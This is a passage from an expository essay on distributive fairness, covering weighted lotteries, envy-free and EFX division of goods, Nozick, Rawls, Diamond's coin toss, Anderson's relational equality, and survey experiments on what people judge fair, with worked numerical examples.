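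Whoever wins the lottery, one patient gets the kidney and the other gets nothing. Giving it to the patient with the stronger claim is closer to a 60–40 division than giving it to the other, so a critic can object that the lottery risks the less fair outcome. Broome has to answer that the chance itself counts as something given to the loser.

When there is more than one kidney, the method of drawing also affects each patient's chances. Jain and colleagues describe a lottery that draws one winner at a time, weighting those who remain in proportion to their claims. Suppose three patients with claims of 3, 2 and 1 need two kidneys. This lottery gives them chances of 85%, 73% and 42%. Strictly proportional chances would be 100%, 67% and 33%, so the patient with the strongest claim would be certain of a kidney and the other two would draw for the second.

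### Can claims have numerical strengths?

The strength of a patient's claim to a kidney, unlike the size of a debt, has no unit of measurement. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the weights that fairness is supposed to require, and that Broome rules out the methods that might have helped. They conclude that fairness does not require claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength. In *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, Sharadin (2016) addresses their objection and states the exact requirement of Broome's theory, which is that each person's relative chance of winning should equal the relative strength of their claim.

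As with pay based on contribution, ranking people's claims is not enough to set their chances in proportion, because the same ranking allows chances of 51% and 49% as well as 99% and 1%. Even a numerical scale is not enough unless its zero means "no claim". Adding 10 to claims of 3 and 2, for example, would keep the gap between them the same but change the chances from 60–40 to 52–48.

Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocating scarce goods has this difficulty, including utilitarian ones. This is only partly right, because the weighted lottery needs more information than some other methods. Giving the kidney to whoever has the strongest claim requires only a ranking of claims, and an equal lottery requires only a list of those who have a claim.

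They also argue that uncertainty is itself a reason for lotteries. An algorithm that estimates how long patients will live, for example, may be wrong about some of them, and always choosing the top-ranked patient means acting on those mistakes. This argument doesn't help much with a single kidney, because if doctors are 70% sure that one patient's claim is stronger, giving that patient the kidney is the best way to get it to the person with the stronger claim. The argument is better when many hospitals or employers rely on the same estimates, because the same error could then make the same people lose every time.

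A weaker requirement than proportionality is also possible. Jain and colleagues reduce Broome's view to two conditions, that a stronger claim should bring a better chance and that nobody with a claim should have no chance. Applying these conditions takes only a ranking of claims and a list of claimants, so they largely avoid the objection. But they allow both the 51–49 and the 99–1 lottery, and a patient with the weaker claim would care greatly which one the hospital used.

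## Division without envy, and when it cannot be had

Weighting a lottery by people's claims, or giving priority to the worse off, requires comparing one person with another. Some economists and mathematicians avoid this by letting each person judge all the shares by their own preferences. A division is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to the economist Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1966. "Envy" here means only that preference, so a person can be content with their own share and still envy somebody else's.

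Need and desert play no part in the test. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have only coins to divide and each wants more, equal shares are the only envy-free division. Other divisions can pass when there are several goods and tastes differ. Suppose the bread lover and the wine lover from earlier have 12 loaves and 12 bottles. Giving each person six of each is envy-free, but giving all the loaves to the bread lover and all the bottles to the wine lover is also envy-free, and both prefer it. To the bread lover, the value of the share rises from 24 bottles to 36.

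One general method is to give everybody the same budget and find prices at which their purchases use up exactly the available goods. Nobody envies anyone, because each person could have bought anyone else's basket. Under standard assumptions about preferences, such prices exist and the result is also Pareto efficient.

### Sharing a cake

*Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Hsu, 2025) traces the first formal model to 1948, when the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus asked how people should share a cake whose parts they value differently. A division among *n* people is *proportional* if everyone gets at least 1/*n* of the cake by their own valuation. Every envy-free division of the whole cake is proportional. If Chloe shares a cake with two others and no share looks bigger to her than her own, hers must be at least a third of the cake by her valuation.

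Two people can always reach an envy-free division by divide-and-choose. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026) gives an early example from the Book of Genesis, where Abraham and Lot divide Canaan. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ana values the chocolate half at 75% of the whole cake, and Ben values it at 40%.

1. Ana cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally. One is two-thirds of the chocolate, and the other is everything else.
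2. Ben takes the piece he prefers, which is the second. It is worth about 73% of the cake to him.
3. Ana gets the first piece, which is worth 50% to her.

Ana gets half by her own valuation whichever piece Ben takes, so she doesn't need to know his tastes. If she does know them, she can cut between the flavours. Ben will still take the vanilla, worth 60% to him, and she will get a piece worth 75% to her.

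Three people need more steps. Gasarch (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, credits the method to John Selfridge and John Conway, who found it independently in the early 1960s. It takes at most five cuts:

1. Ana cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. Ben trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
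3. Chloe picks a piece, then Ben, then Ana. Ben must take the trimmed piece if Chloe has left it.
4. Whichever of Ben and Chloe did not get the trimmed piece cuts the trimmings into three parts of equal value to them. The person with the trimmed piece picks first, Ana second and the cutter last.

Ana doesn't envy the person with the trimmed piece, because she would value it at only a third of the cake even with all the trimmings added back.

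For larger groups, mathematicians had no method with a fixed limit on the number of cuts until 2016, and that limit was a tower of six *n*'s, each the exponent of the one below. The limit came down quickly in late 2026. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) proved that the task takes on the order of *n*³ questions such as "how much is this piece worth to you?", and that no method can do better without using chance. Gasarch reports that eleven researchers contributed the paper, using the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra. Proportional shares, which guarantee everybody 1/*n*, take only on the order of *n* log *n* questions, so ruling out envy is harder.

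A division is *equitable* if everybody gets the same value by their own valuation. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a farm and each spreads 100 points over its three parts. Ana gets the orchard, Ben the meadow and Chloe the wood.

| | Orchard | Meadow | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **40** | 50 | 10 |
| Ben | 30 | **40** | 30 |
| Chloe | 30 | 30 | **40** |

Each of them gets 40 points, so the division is equitable, and it is proportional because 40 is more than a third of 100. But Ana would rather have Ben's meadow, so she envies him. Equitability compares points between people, treating Ana's 40 as equal to Ben's, so doubling all of Ana's numbers would make the division inequitable without changing whom she envies. According to Nautilus' *All Is Not Fair in Cake Cutting and Math*, mathematics can't determine which of these notions to use.

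### When people differ in skill

Dividing goods without envy is harder when people have to make the goods first. Each person's share then includes the hours they work, since 600 coins for 30 hours isn't obviously better than 400 coins for 20. In 1974 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed that when people differ in productive skill, there may be no division that is both Pareto efficient and envy-free.

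Suppose Ivy and Jon have 10 hours each. Ivy can make 20 coins an hour and Jon can make 4. An hour of free time is worth 12 coins to Ivy and 8 to Jon. If both work all 10 hours and take 120 coins each, neither envies the other, because their shares are identical. But Jon has given up free time worth 80 coins to him and made only 40. If Jon did not work, and Ivy kept 130 of the 200 coins she made and gave him 70, both would be better off.

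An efficient division must therefore have Ivy working for all 10 hours and Jon not working. (Jon could work in an efficient division only if he got no coins at all, and then he would envy Ivy.) Now consider how many more coins Ivy should get than Jon:

- Jon's 10 free hours would be worth 120 coins to Ivy, so she envies him unless she gets at least 120 more than he does.
- Those hours are worth only 80 coins to Jon, so he envies her if she gets more than 80 more than he does.

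No gap between Ivy's and Jon's shares satisfies both of them. This conflict could not arise if the coins already existed, because two people who envied each other could swap shares and both gain. If Ivy gets 150 coins and Jon gets 50, they envy each other but can't swap, because Jon would have to do Ivy's 10 hours of work and would make 40 coins instead of 200. The conflict also depends on tastes, since some gap would satisfy them both if Jon minded work more than Ivy did.

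Economists have proposed several substitutes for envy-freeness that an efficient division can satisfy. In 1974, Hal Varian suggested that Jon should count as envying Ivy only if he would take her coins on condition of producing what she produces, which he can't do. Another substitute gives everyone the same potential income. Ivy's and Jon's time could make 240 coins in total, so each starts with 120 and buys back any free time at the rate they could have earned by working. In 1978, Pazner and Schmeidler proposed *egalitarian equivalence*, which requires a single reference bundle that everyone finds as good as their own share. In every row of the table, Ivy works for 10 hours and Jon doesn't work.

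| Substitute | Ivy's coins | Jon's coins | Who still envies the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varian's test | 160 to 200 | 0 to 40 | Jon |
| Equal potential income | 120 | 80 | Ivy |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference of 40 coins and 10 free hours | 160 | 40 | Jon |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference of 140 coins and no free time | 140 | 60 | Ivy |

Under Varian's test, Jon can end up with nothing because he lacks skill. Equal potential income instead makes skill a burden, since Ivy must pay 20 coins for an hour of free time that costs Jon 4. Egalitarian equivalence depends on the reference bundle, much as Fleurbaey's ranking of the bread lover and the wine lover depended on the reference pack. Anyone who picks a substitute for the envy test has to decide how far people should benefit from their talents, a question the envy test seemed to avoid.

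### Goods that nobody can cut

If two heirs both want a house and have nothing else to share, no division is envy-free. Researchers therefore look for divisions in which any envy is small.

A division is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) if anyone who envies another person would stop once we removed one good, usually the best, from that person's share. Such divisions always exist. If a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods (an *additive* valuation), people can reach one by taking turns to pick. Suppose Ana picks first and Ben second. Ben likes each of his picks at least as much as Ana's next one, so he would not envy her if we removed her first pick.

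A division is *envy-free up to any good* (EFX) if one person's envy of another would disappear whichever good we removed from the envied person's share. Hsu's example has two $1 coins and a $5 note. If Alice gets one coin and Bob gets the other coin and the note, the division is EF1, because Alice would not envy Bob if he lost the note. It isn't EFX, because she would still envy him if he lost only the coin. Giving Bob the note and Alice both coins is EFX.

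### Three people and eight goods

Caragiannis, Moulin, Procaccia and three co-authors asked in 2016 whether an EFX division always exists. According to the University of Illinois' *The Mathematics of Impossible Fairness* (2026), more than 1,000 papers have since studied the question under special assumptions. A version of divide-and-choose always produces an EFX division for two people. In 2020 Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved that one always exists for three people with additive valuations.

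When people have more complicated preferences, an EFX division does not always exist. *A Counterexample to EFX* (Akrami, Mayorov and colleagues, April 2026) describes a case with three people and eight goods that has none. There are only 6,561 ways to give eight goods to three people, so a computer can check one set of preferences in seconds, but the number of possible sets of preferences is astronomical. The researchers rewrote the problem as a huge list of true-or-false conditions and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to meet them all at once. The solver took about 30 hours to prove that no counterexample exists with seven goods, and about 20 hours to find one with eight.

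That counterexample consists of three rankings of all 256 possible bundles, so it is hard to see why it works. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) then gave a symmetrical one that a person can check by hand. A similar proof by Akrami and colleagues uses two goods of type A, two of type B, two of type C, and single goods x and y. The table gives Ana's values.

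| Bundle | Value to Ana |
|---|---|
| A and y | 6 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A and x | 4 |
| y and either B or C | 3 |
| A and either B or C | 2 |
| Any other pair, or any single good | 1 |

Ben's values are the same with B in place of A and A in place of B, and Chloe's are the same with C and A exchanged. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a larger bundle is worth as much as the best pair in it. Then, apart from versions in which people trade roles, there is only one EFX division. Ana gets A and y, Ben gets B, C, C and x, and Chloe gets A and B. Ana's share is worth 6 to her, and Ben's is worth at most 5.
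2. Now let B, C and x together be worth 7 to Ana, and make the matching change for Ben and Chloe. If we remove one C from Ben's share, what remains is worth 7 to Ana, so this division is no longer EFX.
3. The change does not create any new EFX division. Each special triple contains x, so only one person can have one. If Ana has hers, Ben must have A and C, and Chloe must have A and B. That leaves y, and whichever share it joins, Ben or Chloe will envy the owner.

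EFX is precisely defined, and anyone can check whether a given division satisfies it, but no division among these three people does.

Mackenzie and Suzuki's counterexample works even with ordinary preferences, where each extra good adds less value the more a person already has. In a related example, they showed that every division leaves someone who values their own share at less than 90% of another person's share, even after some good is removed from that other share.

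Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation*, list many cases in which an EFX division does exist, including:

- any number of people with identical preferences;
- three people with additive valuations, or with any preferences and at most seven goods;
- four people with additive valuations and at most nine goods;
- any number of people, *n*, if they may leave up to *n* − 2 goods unallocated.

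The last result implies that three people can always find an EFX division if they give one good to charity. The paper itself, dated 30 November, adds a case in which three people have fairly general preferences and two of them do not disagree too sharply about how to split a set of goods in two.

The original 2016 question, whether an EFX division of goods always exists when valuations are additive, remains open for four or more people. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists it as unsolved. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) showed that an EFX division of chores may not exist even with additive valuations. Epoch AI takes this as some evidence that the same may be true of goods.

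### Low envy and waste

Even when a division with little envy exists, it may be wasteful. With additive valuations, some division is always both EF1 and Pareto efficient, for instance the one that maximises the product of everyone's values. Three papers from 2026 show that this can fail when extra goods add less and less value. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) gives an example with two people and six goods. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example with eight goods in which some other division makes both people better off than any EF1 division does. Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*, proved that if every extra good is worth something, two people can face this conflict between EF1 and efficiency with eight goods but never with seven.

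EFX can conflict with efficiency even when valuations are additive. Suppose two heirs each value a ring at 2. Only the first wants the piano and only the second wants the boat, and each values that item at 1. If the first gets the ring and the piano, the second envies the first even after we take away the piano. An EFX division therefore has to give one heir the ring and the other both the piano and the boat, even though the heir with the ring values one of those items at 1 and its new owner values it at nothing.

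That example depends on goods that somebody doesn't want at all. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, found one with four people in which everyone values all eight goods:

| | x | y | a | b | c | d | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
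| Person 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

One EFX division gives x to person 1; y to person 2; c, d and p to person 3; and a, b and q to person 4. Their shares are worth 7, 7, 8 and 6 to them. If person 2 instead gets b, c and q, person 3 gets y and p, and person 4 gets a and d, the values are 7, 8, 8 and 6, so person 2 gains and nobody loses. But the new division isn't EFX, because person 4 would envy person 3 even if p were removed from person 3's share. For every EFX division of these goods, some other division is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

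Equitability and envy-freeness can also conflict, even when both are relaxed to allow for one good. Hosseini and colleagues constructed a case with 113 people and 341 goods in which no division satisfies both.

Another way to guarantee a solution is to ignore some kinds of envy. *Rawlsian equity* (Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez, 2026) does this for cases in which each person gets one object, such as a room in a dormitory. Suppose Ana gets her fifth choice and envies Ben, whose room she ranks fourth and he ranks second. Her envy counts because even his room would be a worse result for her than it is for him. It would not count if she ranked his room first. With a fixed order for breaking ties, an allocation without envy that counts always exists, though sometimes no such allocation is efficient. But the rule has to treat Ana's fourth choice as worse than Ben's second, and the original envy test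 avoided such comparisons between people.

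## Fair procedures, fair chances and equal standing

Every test so far has compared people's final shares with things such as their needs, their work or what others got. Suppose that in each of two workshops, Ana has 600 coins, Ben 400 and Chloe 200. In the first, the three agreed beforehand to pay by output. In the second, they agreed on equal shares, and Ana then stole 200 of Chloe's coins. Every inequality index gives both workshops the same score, and in both the shares match what each person produced. Some philosophers conclude that fairness depends on how people got their shares, or on how they treat one another, so no measure of the shares alone can show whether a division is fair.

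### Nozick's entitlement theory

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known theory of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sets it out, the theory has three parts:

- *Just acquisition*: people may come to own things that nobody owns, provided they leave enough for others.
- *Just transfer*: owners may sell or give what they own to anyone who agrees to take it.
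- *Rectification*: when somebody has broken these rules, for instance by theft or fraud, the wrong needs putting right.

Nozick argued that a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold, however unequal the holdings are. On his view, desert is irrelevant, so a vicious grandchild who inherits a fortune is entitled to it. He concluded that the state may do no more than protect people's lives, liberty and property and enforce their contracts.

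Nozick called a principle *patterned* if it ties people's shares to some characteristic, such as need or merit, or to a weighted mixture of several. His argument against patterns features the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain:

1. Suppose a society has exactly the distribution your favourite pattern requires, such as equal wealth.
2. People who are entitled to their shares may use them as they like, so long as they don't harm others.
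3. A million people choose to buy tickets to watch Chamberlain, who gets 25 cents from each ticket and so earns an extra $250,000.
4. If people move from a just distribution to another one by voluntary transfers, the new one is also just.
5. So the new distribution is just, although it no longer fits the pattern.

Anyone who wanted to keep the pattern would have to keep stopping such payments or taking back the proceeds.

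### Objections to transfer, acquisition and rectification

As Pomona College's *Nozick on Justice* points out, the argument relies on how obviously wrong it would be to forbid people to pay to watch basketball. But a tax on Chamberlain's earnings doesn't forbid anyone to watch him. Step 2 is plausible if it means that the fans may spend their money. Nozick's conclusion also requires that Chamberlain be entitled to keep all of it, which a believer in equal shares has no reason to grant at the start.

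In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, Cohen (2009) attacked step 4. Each fan agrees to pay 25 cents but may not have thought about the power a very rich person can gain over others. People who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born, will live with the result too. Cohen therefore thought patterns can preserve liberty.

A pattern can also be loose. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest principles such as "redistribute to break up a monopoly, and otherwise leave people's holdings alone". This principle would leave Chamberlain's earnings alone. The Chamberlain example works best against the view that wealth should be exactly equal at every moment, which few egalitarians hold.

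Gifts and bequests raise a further problem, because Chamberlain's heirs would receive his money without having played basketball. The philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that dead people don't exist and so can't give anything away, which would allow a tax on all bequests even if living people may give freely. Michael Allingham proposed taxing only what people pass on after receiving it as a gift. If Ana inherits 300 coins and leaves 500 to her daughter, 300 of the 500 would be taxable.

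The theory also needs to explain how people first came to own things. Nozick started from the English philosopher John Locke's idea that people acquire unowned things by mixing their labour with them. He questioned this idea by asking whether pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea would make him own the sea or merely waste the juice. He also interpreted Locke's condition about leaving enough for others weakly, so that others must still be able to use such things but need not be able to acquire any.

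Suppose Ana fences off the only field in a valley and hires Ben and Chloe to work on it for slightly more than they used to gather there. They are no worse off, so the weak condition seems to allow it. Yet if Ben had fenced the field a day earlier, Ana would be working for him. Vallentyne, in *Distributive Justice*, describes a left-libertarian alternative, on which people own themselves fully but natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Ana could keep the field if she paid its market rent into a common fund. If the rent was 90 coins a week and the three shared the fund equally, each would get 30. Some critics think this takes away too much of Ana's liberty, while critics of Nozick's version think it allows too much inequality.

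Rectification is the least developed part of Nozick's theory, though it may matter most in practice, since conquest, theft and slavery lie behind much of the property people hold today. Nozick asked what to do when nobody can trace the effects of a wrong, what happens when the victims are dead, and whether old wrongs matter less as time passes. He admitted that he knew of no thorough treatment of these questions. If Ana's grandfather stole his tools from Chloe's grandmother, Ana might owe Chloe the price of the tools, everything Chloe's family would have earned with them, or nothing. Nozick suggested that a principle close to Rawls's difference principle might serve for rectification, so even his theory might require a patterned distribution for a while.

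In the original workshop, we can't use his theory to choose between the four ways of dividing the 1,200 coins, because the table doesn't show who owned the materials, how the owners got them or what the three agreed. Any of the four divisions could be just, and so could giving all the coins to Ana if she owned everything and the others had volunteered.

### Fair bets

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. Sharing a cake is an example of *perfect procedural justice* if the cutter takes the last piece, because we know that equal shares are fair and this procedure reliably produces them. A criminal trial is *imperfect*, because we know that only the guilty should be convicted, but no set of rules always achieves this. *Pure procedural justice* applies when there is no separate standard for the right result, so whatever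 a fair procedure produces is fair.

Rawls's example is a series of fair bets, made voluntarily and without cheating, with an average gain of zero. If Ana, Ben and Chloe start with 400 coins each and gamble until Ben has all 1,200, the result is fair, or at least not unfair. But the bets must actually take place. Ben can't seize the others' coins and justify it by saying they might have lost them at dice. Fair bets could have led to any distribution of the coins, so by that reasoning almost any distribution would count as fair.

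Rawls wanted a society's economy to work this way, so that nobody has to track how each individual is doing relative to every other. Unlike Nozick, he thought this was possible only if the surrounding institutions are just, which requires equal liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle. So he still measures shares, but to judge institutions by the prospects they give the worst off rather than to check whether Ben's 1,200 coins are too many.

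### Diamond's coin toss

Suppose Ana and Ben have equally strong claims to a single dose of medicine. We could give it to Ana, or we could toss a coin. Only one of them gets the dose either way, but tossing the coin seems fairer. The economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case like this to argue against the economist John Harsanyi, who had derived a kind of utilitarianism from axioms about rational choice under risk.

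One of these axioms is *independence*. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states it, if one prospect is better than another, adding a chance of some third prospect to both doesn't change which is better. In Harsanyi's theory, the same goes for prospects that are equally good, and this rules out any preference for the coin:

1. Giving the dose to Ana and giving it to Ben are equally good, because their claims are equal.
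2. Turn each of these into a gamble by adding a 50% chance that Ana gets the dose instead. By independence, the two gambles are equally good.
3. In one gamble, Ana gets the dose whatever happens. The other gamble is the coin toss.
4. So tossing the coin is exactly as good as giving the dose to Ana.

*Fairness, risk preferences and independence* shows that even a very weak concern for fair chances conflicts with this axiom.

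Diamond's case separates judging people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out (*ex ante*) from judging the results afterwards (*ex post*). The difference is clearer if we add an option in which a courier is equally likely to bring a dose for each person or no doses at all.

| | If heads, or the courier succeeds | If tails, or the courier fails | Ana's and Ben's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
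| Give the dose to Ana | Ana | Ana | 100% and 0% |
| Toss a coin | Ana | Ben | 50% and 50% |
| Send the courier | Both | Neither | 50% and 50% |

Someone who cares only about equal prospects will rank the coin and the courier equally, and both above giving the dose to Ana. Someone who cares only about equal results will prefer the courier and rank the other two equally. A utilitarian like Harsanyi will count all three as equally good, since each provides one dose on average. Anyone who thinks the courier is fairer than the coin, and the coin fairer than choosing Ana, must care about both prospects and results.

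A prioritarian also has to choose whether to take the square root of each person's expected welfare or of the welfare they end up with. If a dose is worth 1 unit of welfare, the first method gives the coin toss 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 and the gift to Ana 1. The second method, which takes square roots of the results and then averages, gives both 1. The prioritarian who took the worse bet on Tom's behalf was using the second method.

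Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe a related conflict about welfare. An evaluation can both respect everyone's prospects and judge by results if people accept the same probabilities, but not if they disagree about them. Suppose Ana and Ben have 400 coins each, and welfare is the square root of coins. They support rival teams and bet 300 coins against each other, each 80% sure of winning. The bet raises each person's expected welfare from 20 to about 23.2, so both want it. But whoever wins, their total welfare will fall from 40 to about 36.5.

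Harsanyi replied to Diamond in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975). He doubted that tossing a coin makes anything fairer. He also argued that even if equal chances mattered, the coin would be unnecessary, because what he called the great lottery of life, which settles who is born as whom, had already given everyone an equal chance of being the person who gets the dose.

This reply would justify too much. If an imaginary lottery before birth makes it fair to pick Ana, it also makes it fair for Ana to take Chloe's coins, since Chloe had the same chance of being born as Ana. Rawls seems right here to require that the procedure actually take place. A defender of Harsanyi could better argue that a coin toss is useful because it guards against a biased official, which doesn't require chances to matter in themselves. But tossing the coin still seems fairer when nobody is biased.

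The economist Mark Machina illustrated another difficulty in 1989 with a parent who has one treat for two children. If tossing a coin is better than giving the treat to either child, it seems the parent should toss again once the coin has chosen one. The natural answer is that the other child has already had a fair chance. But someone who considers only future results can't give that answer, so the parent's preference for the coin makes sense only if the past counts. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replaced Harsanyi's independence axiom with others that allow a preference for the coin.

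If the workshop had one spare bedroom and Ana and Ben had equal claims to it, they could toss a coin for it. Knowing who sleeps there wouldn't tell us whether they did, because the final distribution doesn't show what chances each person had.

### Equality as a relationship

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians had forgotten that movements for equality opposed hierarchies in which some people dominate, exclude or demean others. Luck egalitarians instead set out to compensate people for bad luck. She argued that they abandon people who made bad choices and help the unlucky out of contemptuous pity, because the unlucky base their claims to help on being inferior in talents or personal qualities.

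Her alternative, *democratic equality*, is a relational view. People are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions to the others by principles the others can accept, and nobody has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing. Shares of goods matter mainly as a means to such relationships. People are entitled throughout their lives to enough to escape oppression and take part as equal citizens. In the United States, this includes literacy in English but not in a second language, and decent food but not a gourmet's diet. It also includes things that money transfers cannot provide, such as gay people's freedom to be open about themselves without fear.

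Unlike Nozick, Anderson doesn't think that consent makes a relationship acceptable. She holds that contracts into slavery or servitude are void, because other people have a duty to respect a person's dignity even if she gives them permission not to. She also rejects Eric Rakowski's claim that people who choose dangerous jobs, such as mining or firefighting, have no claim to medical care if they are injured. She imagines the people who use the mined metal and rely on the firefighters telling an injured worker that he has no claim to care. Because these people asked for the dangerous work to be done, they can't disclaim responsibility for its risks.

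Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe get 400 coins each, but Ana owns the workshop and can dismiss the others at will, so Ben laughs at her jokes and keeps his opinions to himself. Anderson would object to this even though the Gini coefficient is 0. She could accept a division of 600, 400 and 200 if the three had settled the rules as equals and Chloe had another income to live on. To apply her view, we need to know who can give orders to whom and what happens to someone who refuses.

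Richard Arneson (1999), one of the luck egalitarians she criticised, replied that relationships matter because of what they do to people's lives. If perfectly equal relationships left everyone miserable, he would accept less equal ones to make their lives better. Because he measures well-being by what is objectively worthwhile, he can still say that a servant who is content to be ordered about has a life that is going badly. The two views therefore differ less in practice than they first appear to.

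He also denied that his view involves pity or envy, because as a prioritarian he doesn't rely on comparisons between people. Like critics of the sufficientarian view, he objected that Anderson's threshold provides no basis in justice for choosing among people above it, and that guaranteeing it to everyone could take unlimited resources when some people are very hard to raise to it.

In Arneson's last argument, park rangers can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in an unforeseen blizzard, experienced climbers who accepted a known risk, or drunken tourists who ignored the warning signs. He thinks the children have the strongest claim, partly because they are the least responsible for their danger. Most people would probably agree, but the example shows only that responsibility matters when we can't help everyone. Anderson could accept that without letting officials judge how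 responsibly people have lived before deciding what they get.

Arneson concedes that officials would rarely have the information for such judgements, and that Anderson's ideals might be a reasonably good way of putting his own into practice. Unlike Anderson, he would allow invading people's privacy, or giving some citizens less say in politics, when this would make lives go better and distribute the gains fairly.

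## What people judge to be fair

Arneson's case of the park rangers relies on a guess that most people would save the schoolchildren first. Philosophers often make guesses like this, and since the late 1970s researchers have tested some of these guesses by asking people to divide things.

### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

*On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) describes a survey on how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who had five minutes to answer this extra question at the end of their entrance examination. Each applicant saw only one version of the question.

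In the needs version, the two men want the fruit only for its vitamins. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. In the tastes version, Jones loves grapefruit and would pay up to $1.00 a pound for it, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The numbers are therefore the same in both versions, measured in milligrams in the first and cents per pound in the second.

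| Jones gets | Smith gets | Their totals | Chosen for needs | Chosen for tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | the same | 600 and 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | everything else | 600 and 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | everything else | 800 and 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | everything else | 900 and 750 | 8% | 24% |
| 12 grapefruit | everything else | 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 35% |

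Most people wanted the men to get equal amounts of the vitamin, but far fewer wanted to equalize how much the men liked their fruit.

This is a problem for any formula that uses only the welfare each person would get from each division. Such formulas, called *welfarist*, include utilitarianism, maximin and the prioritarian sum. With the totals in the table, utilitarianism gives Jones all the grapefruit, because 1,800 is the largest sum, and maximin gives him eight, because 800 is the highest minimum. Each formula gives the same division for vitamins as for tastes, since the numbers are identical. Yaari and Bar-Hillel tried nine rules, including several that imitate bargaining, and each gave the same answer to both questions.

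A welfarist could reply that the two questions differ, because Smith may get just as much welfare from fruit even if he would pay less for it, whereas he certainly gets less vitamin. That seems a fair point. Another reply is to use one rule for needs and a different one for tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel thought this would work for tidy invented problems but not for most real ones, where needs and tastes are mixed. They mention Dworkin's sculptor, whose expensive materials could count as a need, a taste or neither.

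A further question avoids the first reply, because both men's interests are again in health. Grapefruit now contain vitamin F and avocados contain vitamin G. Jones needs F but can absorb it only with half as much G, and Smith needs only G. The possible pairs of totals are the same as before, so a welfarist rule must pick the same pair. But only 37% of respondents now chose 800 and 800, while 38% chose 1,200 and 600. This is probably because totals of 1,200 and 600 now come from giving each man six avocados, the fruit they both need, and giving Jones all the grapefruit, which are no use to Smith. Many respondents seem to have considered how the fruit was divided as well as how much each man benefited.

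The researchers also varied Smith's need. If he gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, equal vitamins means leaving Jones just four grapefruit, and 82% still chose that. If he gets 9.1 milligrams, Jones would keep only two. Support for equality then fell to 38%, and 27% preferred to let Jones keep six. So people were willing to make up for a bad metabolism, but only up to a point. Maximin would keep taking fruit from Jones as Smith's metabolism got worse, which is the problem of bottomless pits again. People were less willing to make up for weak tastes. When Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound, the share who equalised the totals fell from 28% to 6%, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit.

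Some questions barely produced a majority. In one, a man leaves $1,000 to his two sons, who aren't on speaking terms. One is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200 and the other that it is worth $800. Fifty-two percent of respondents gave each brother $500. The rest gave them $600 and $400 respectively, so that each would believe he had received half.

### A six-dollar bonus in sixty countries

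Jones and Smith are fictional, so nobody gained or lost by the answers. Later researchers used real money, though at first they used windfalls that nobody had earned. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attitudes to inequality* that every view of fairness recommends splitting unearned money equally, so these experiments could not tell the views apart. The economist James Konow had students in Los Angeles divide money between two people who had worked for it. The students received none of the money themselves, and they mostly divided it in proportion to output.

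The largest study of this kind is *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in September 2026. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries took part, most of them in a 2018 round of the Gallup World Poll. It worked as follows:

1. Workers on an online labour market did a job, and the researchers put them in pairs.
2. In each pair, one worker provisionally earned a bonus of $6 and the other earned nothing.
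3. A member of the public, called a *spectator*, learned how the bonus had come about and could leave it alone or redistribute it. The choice decided what two real workers received.

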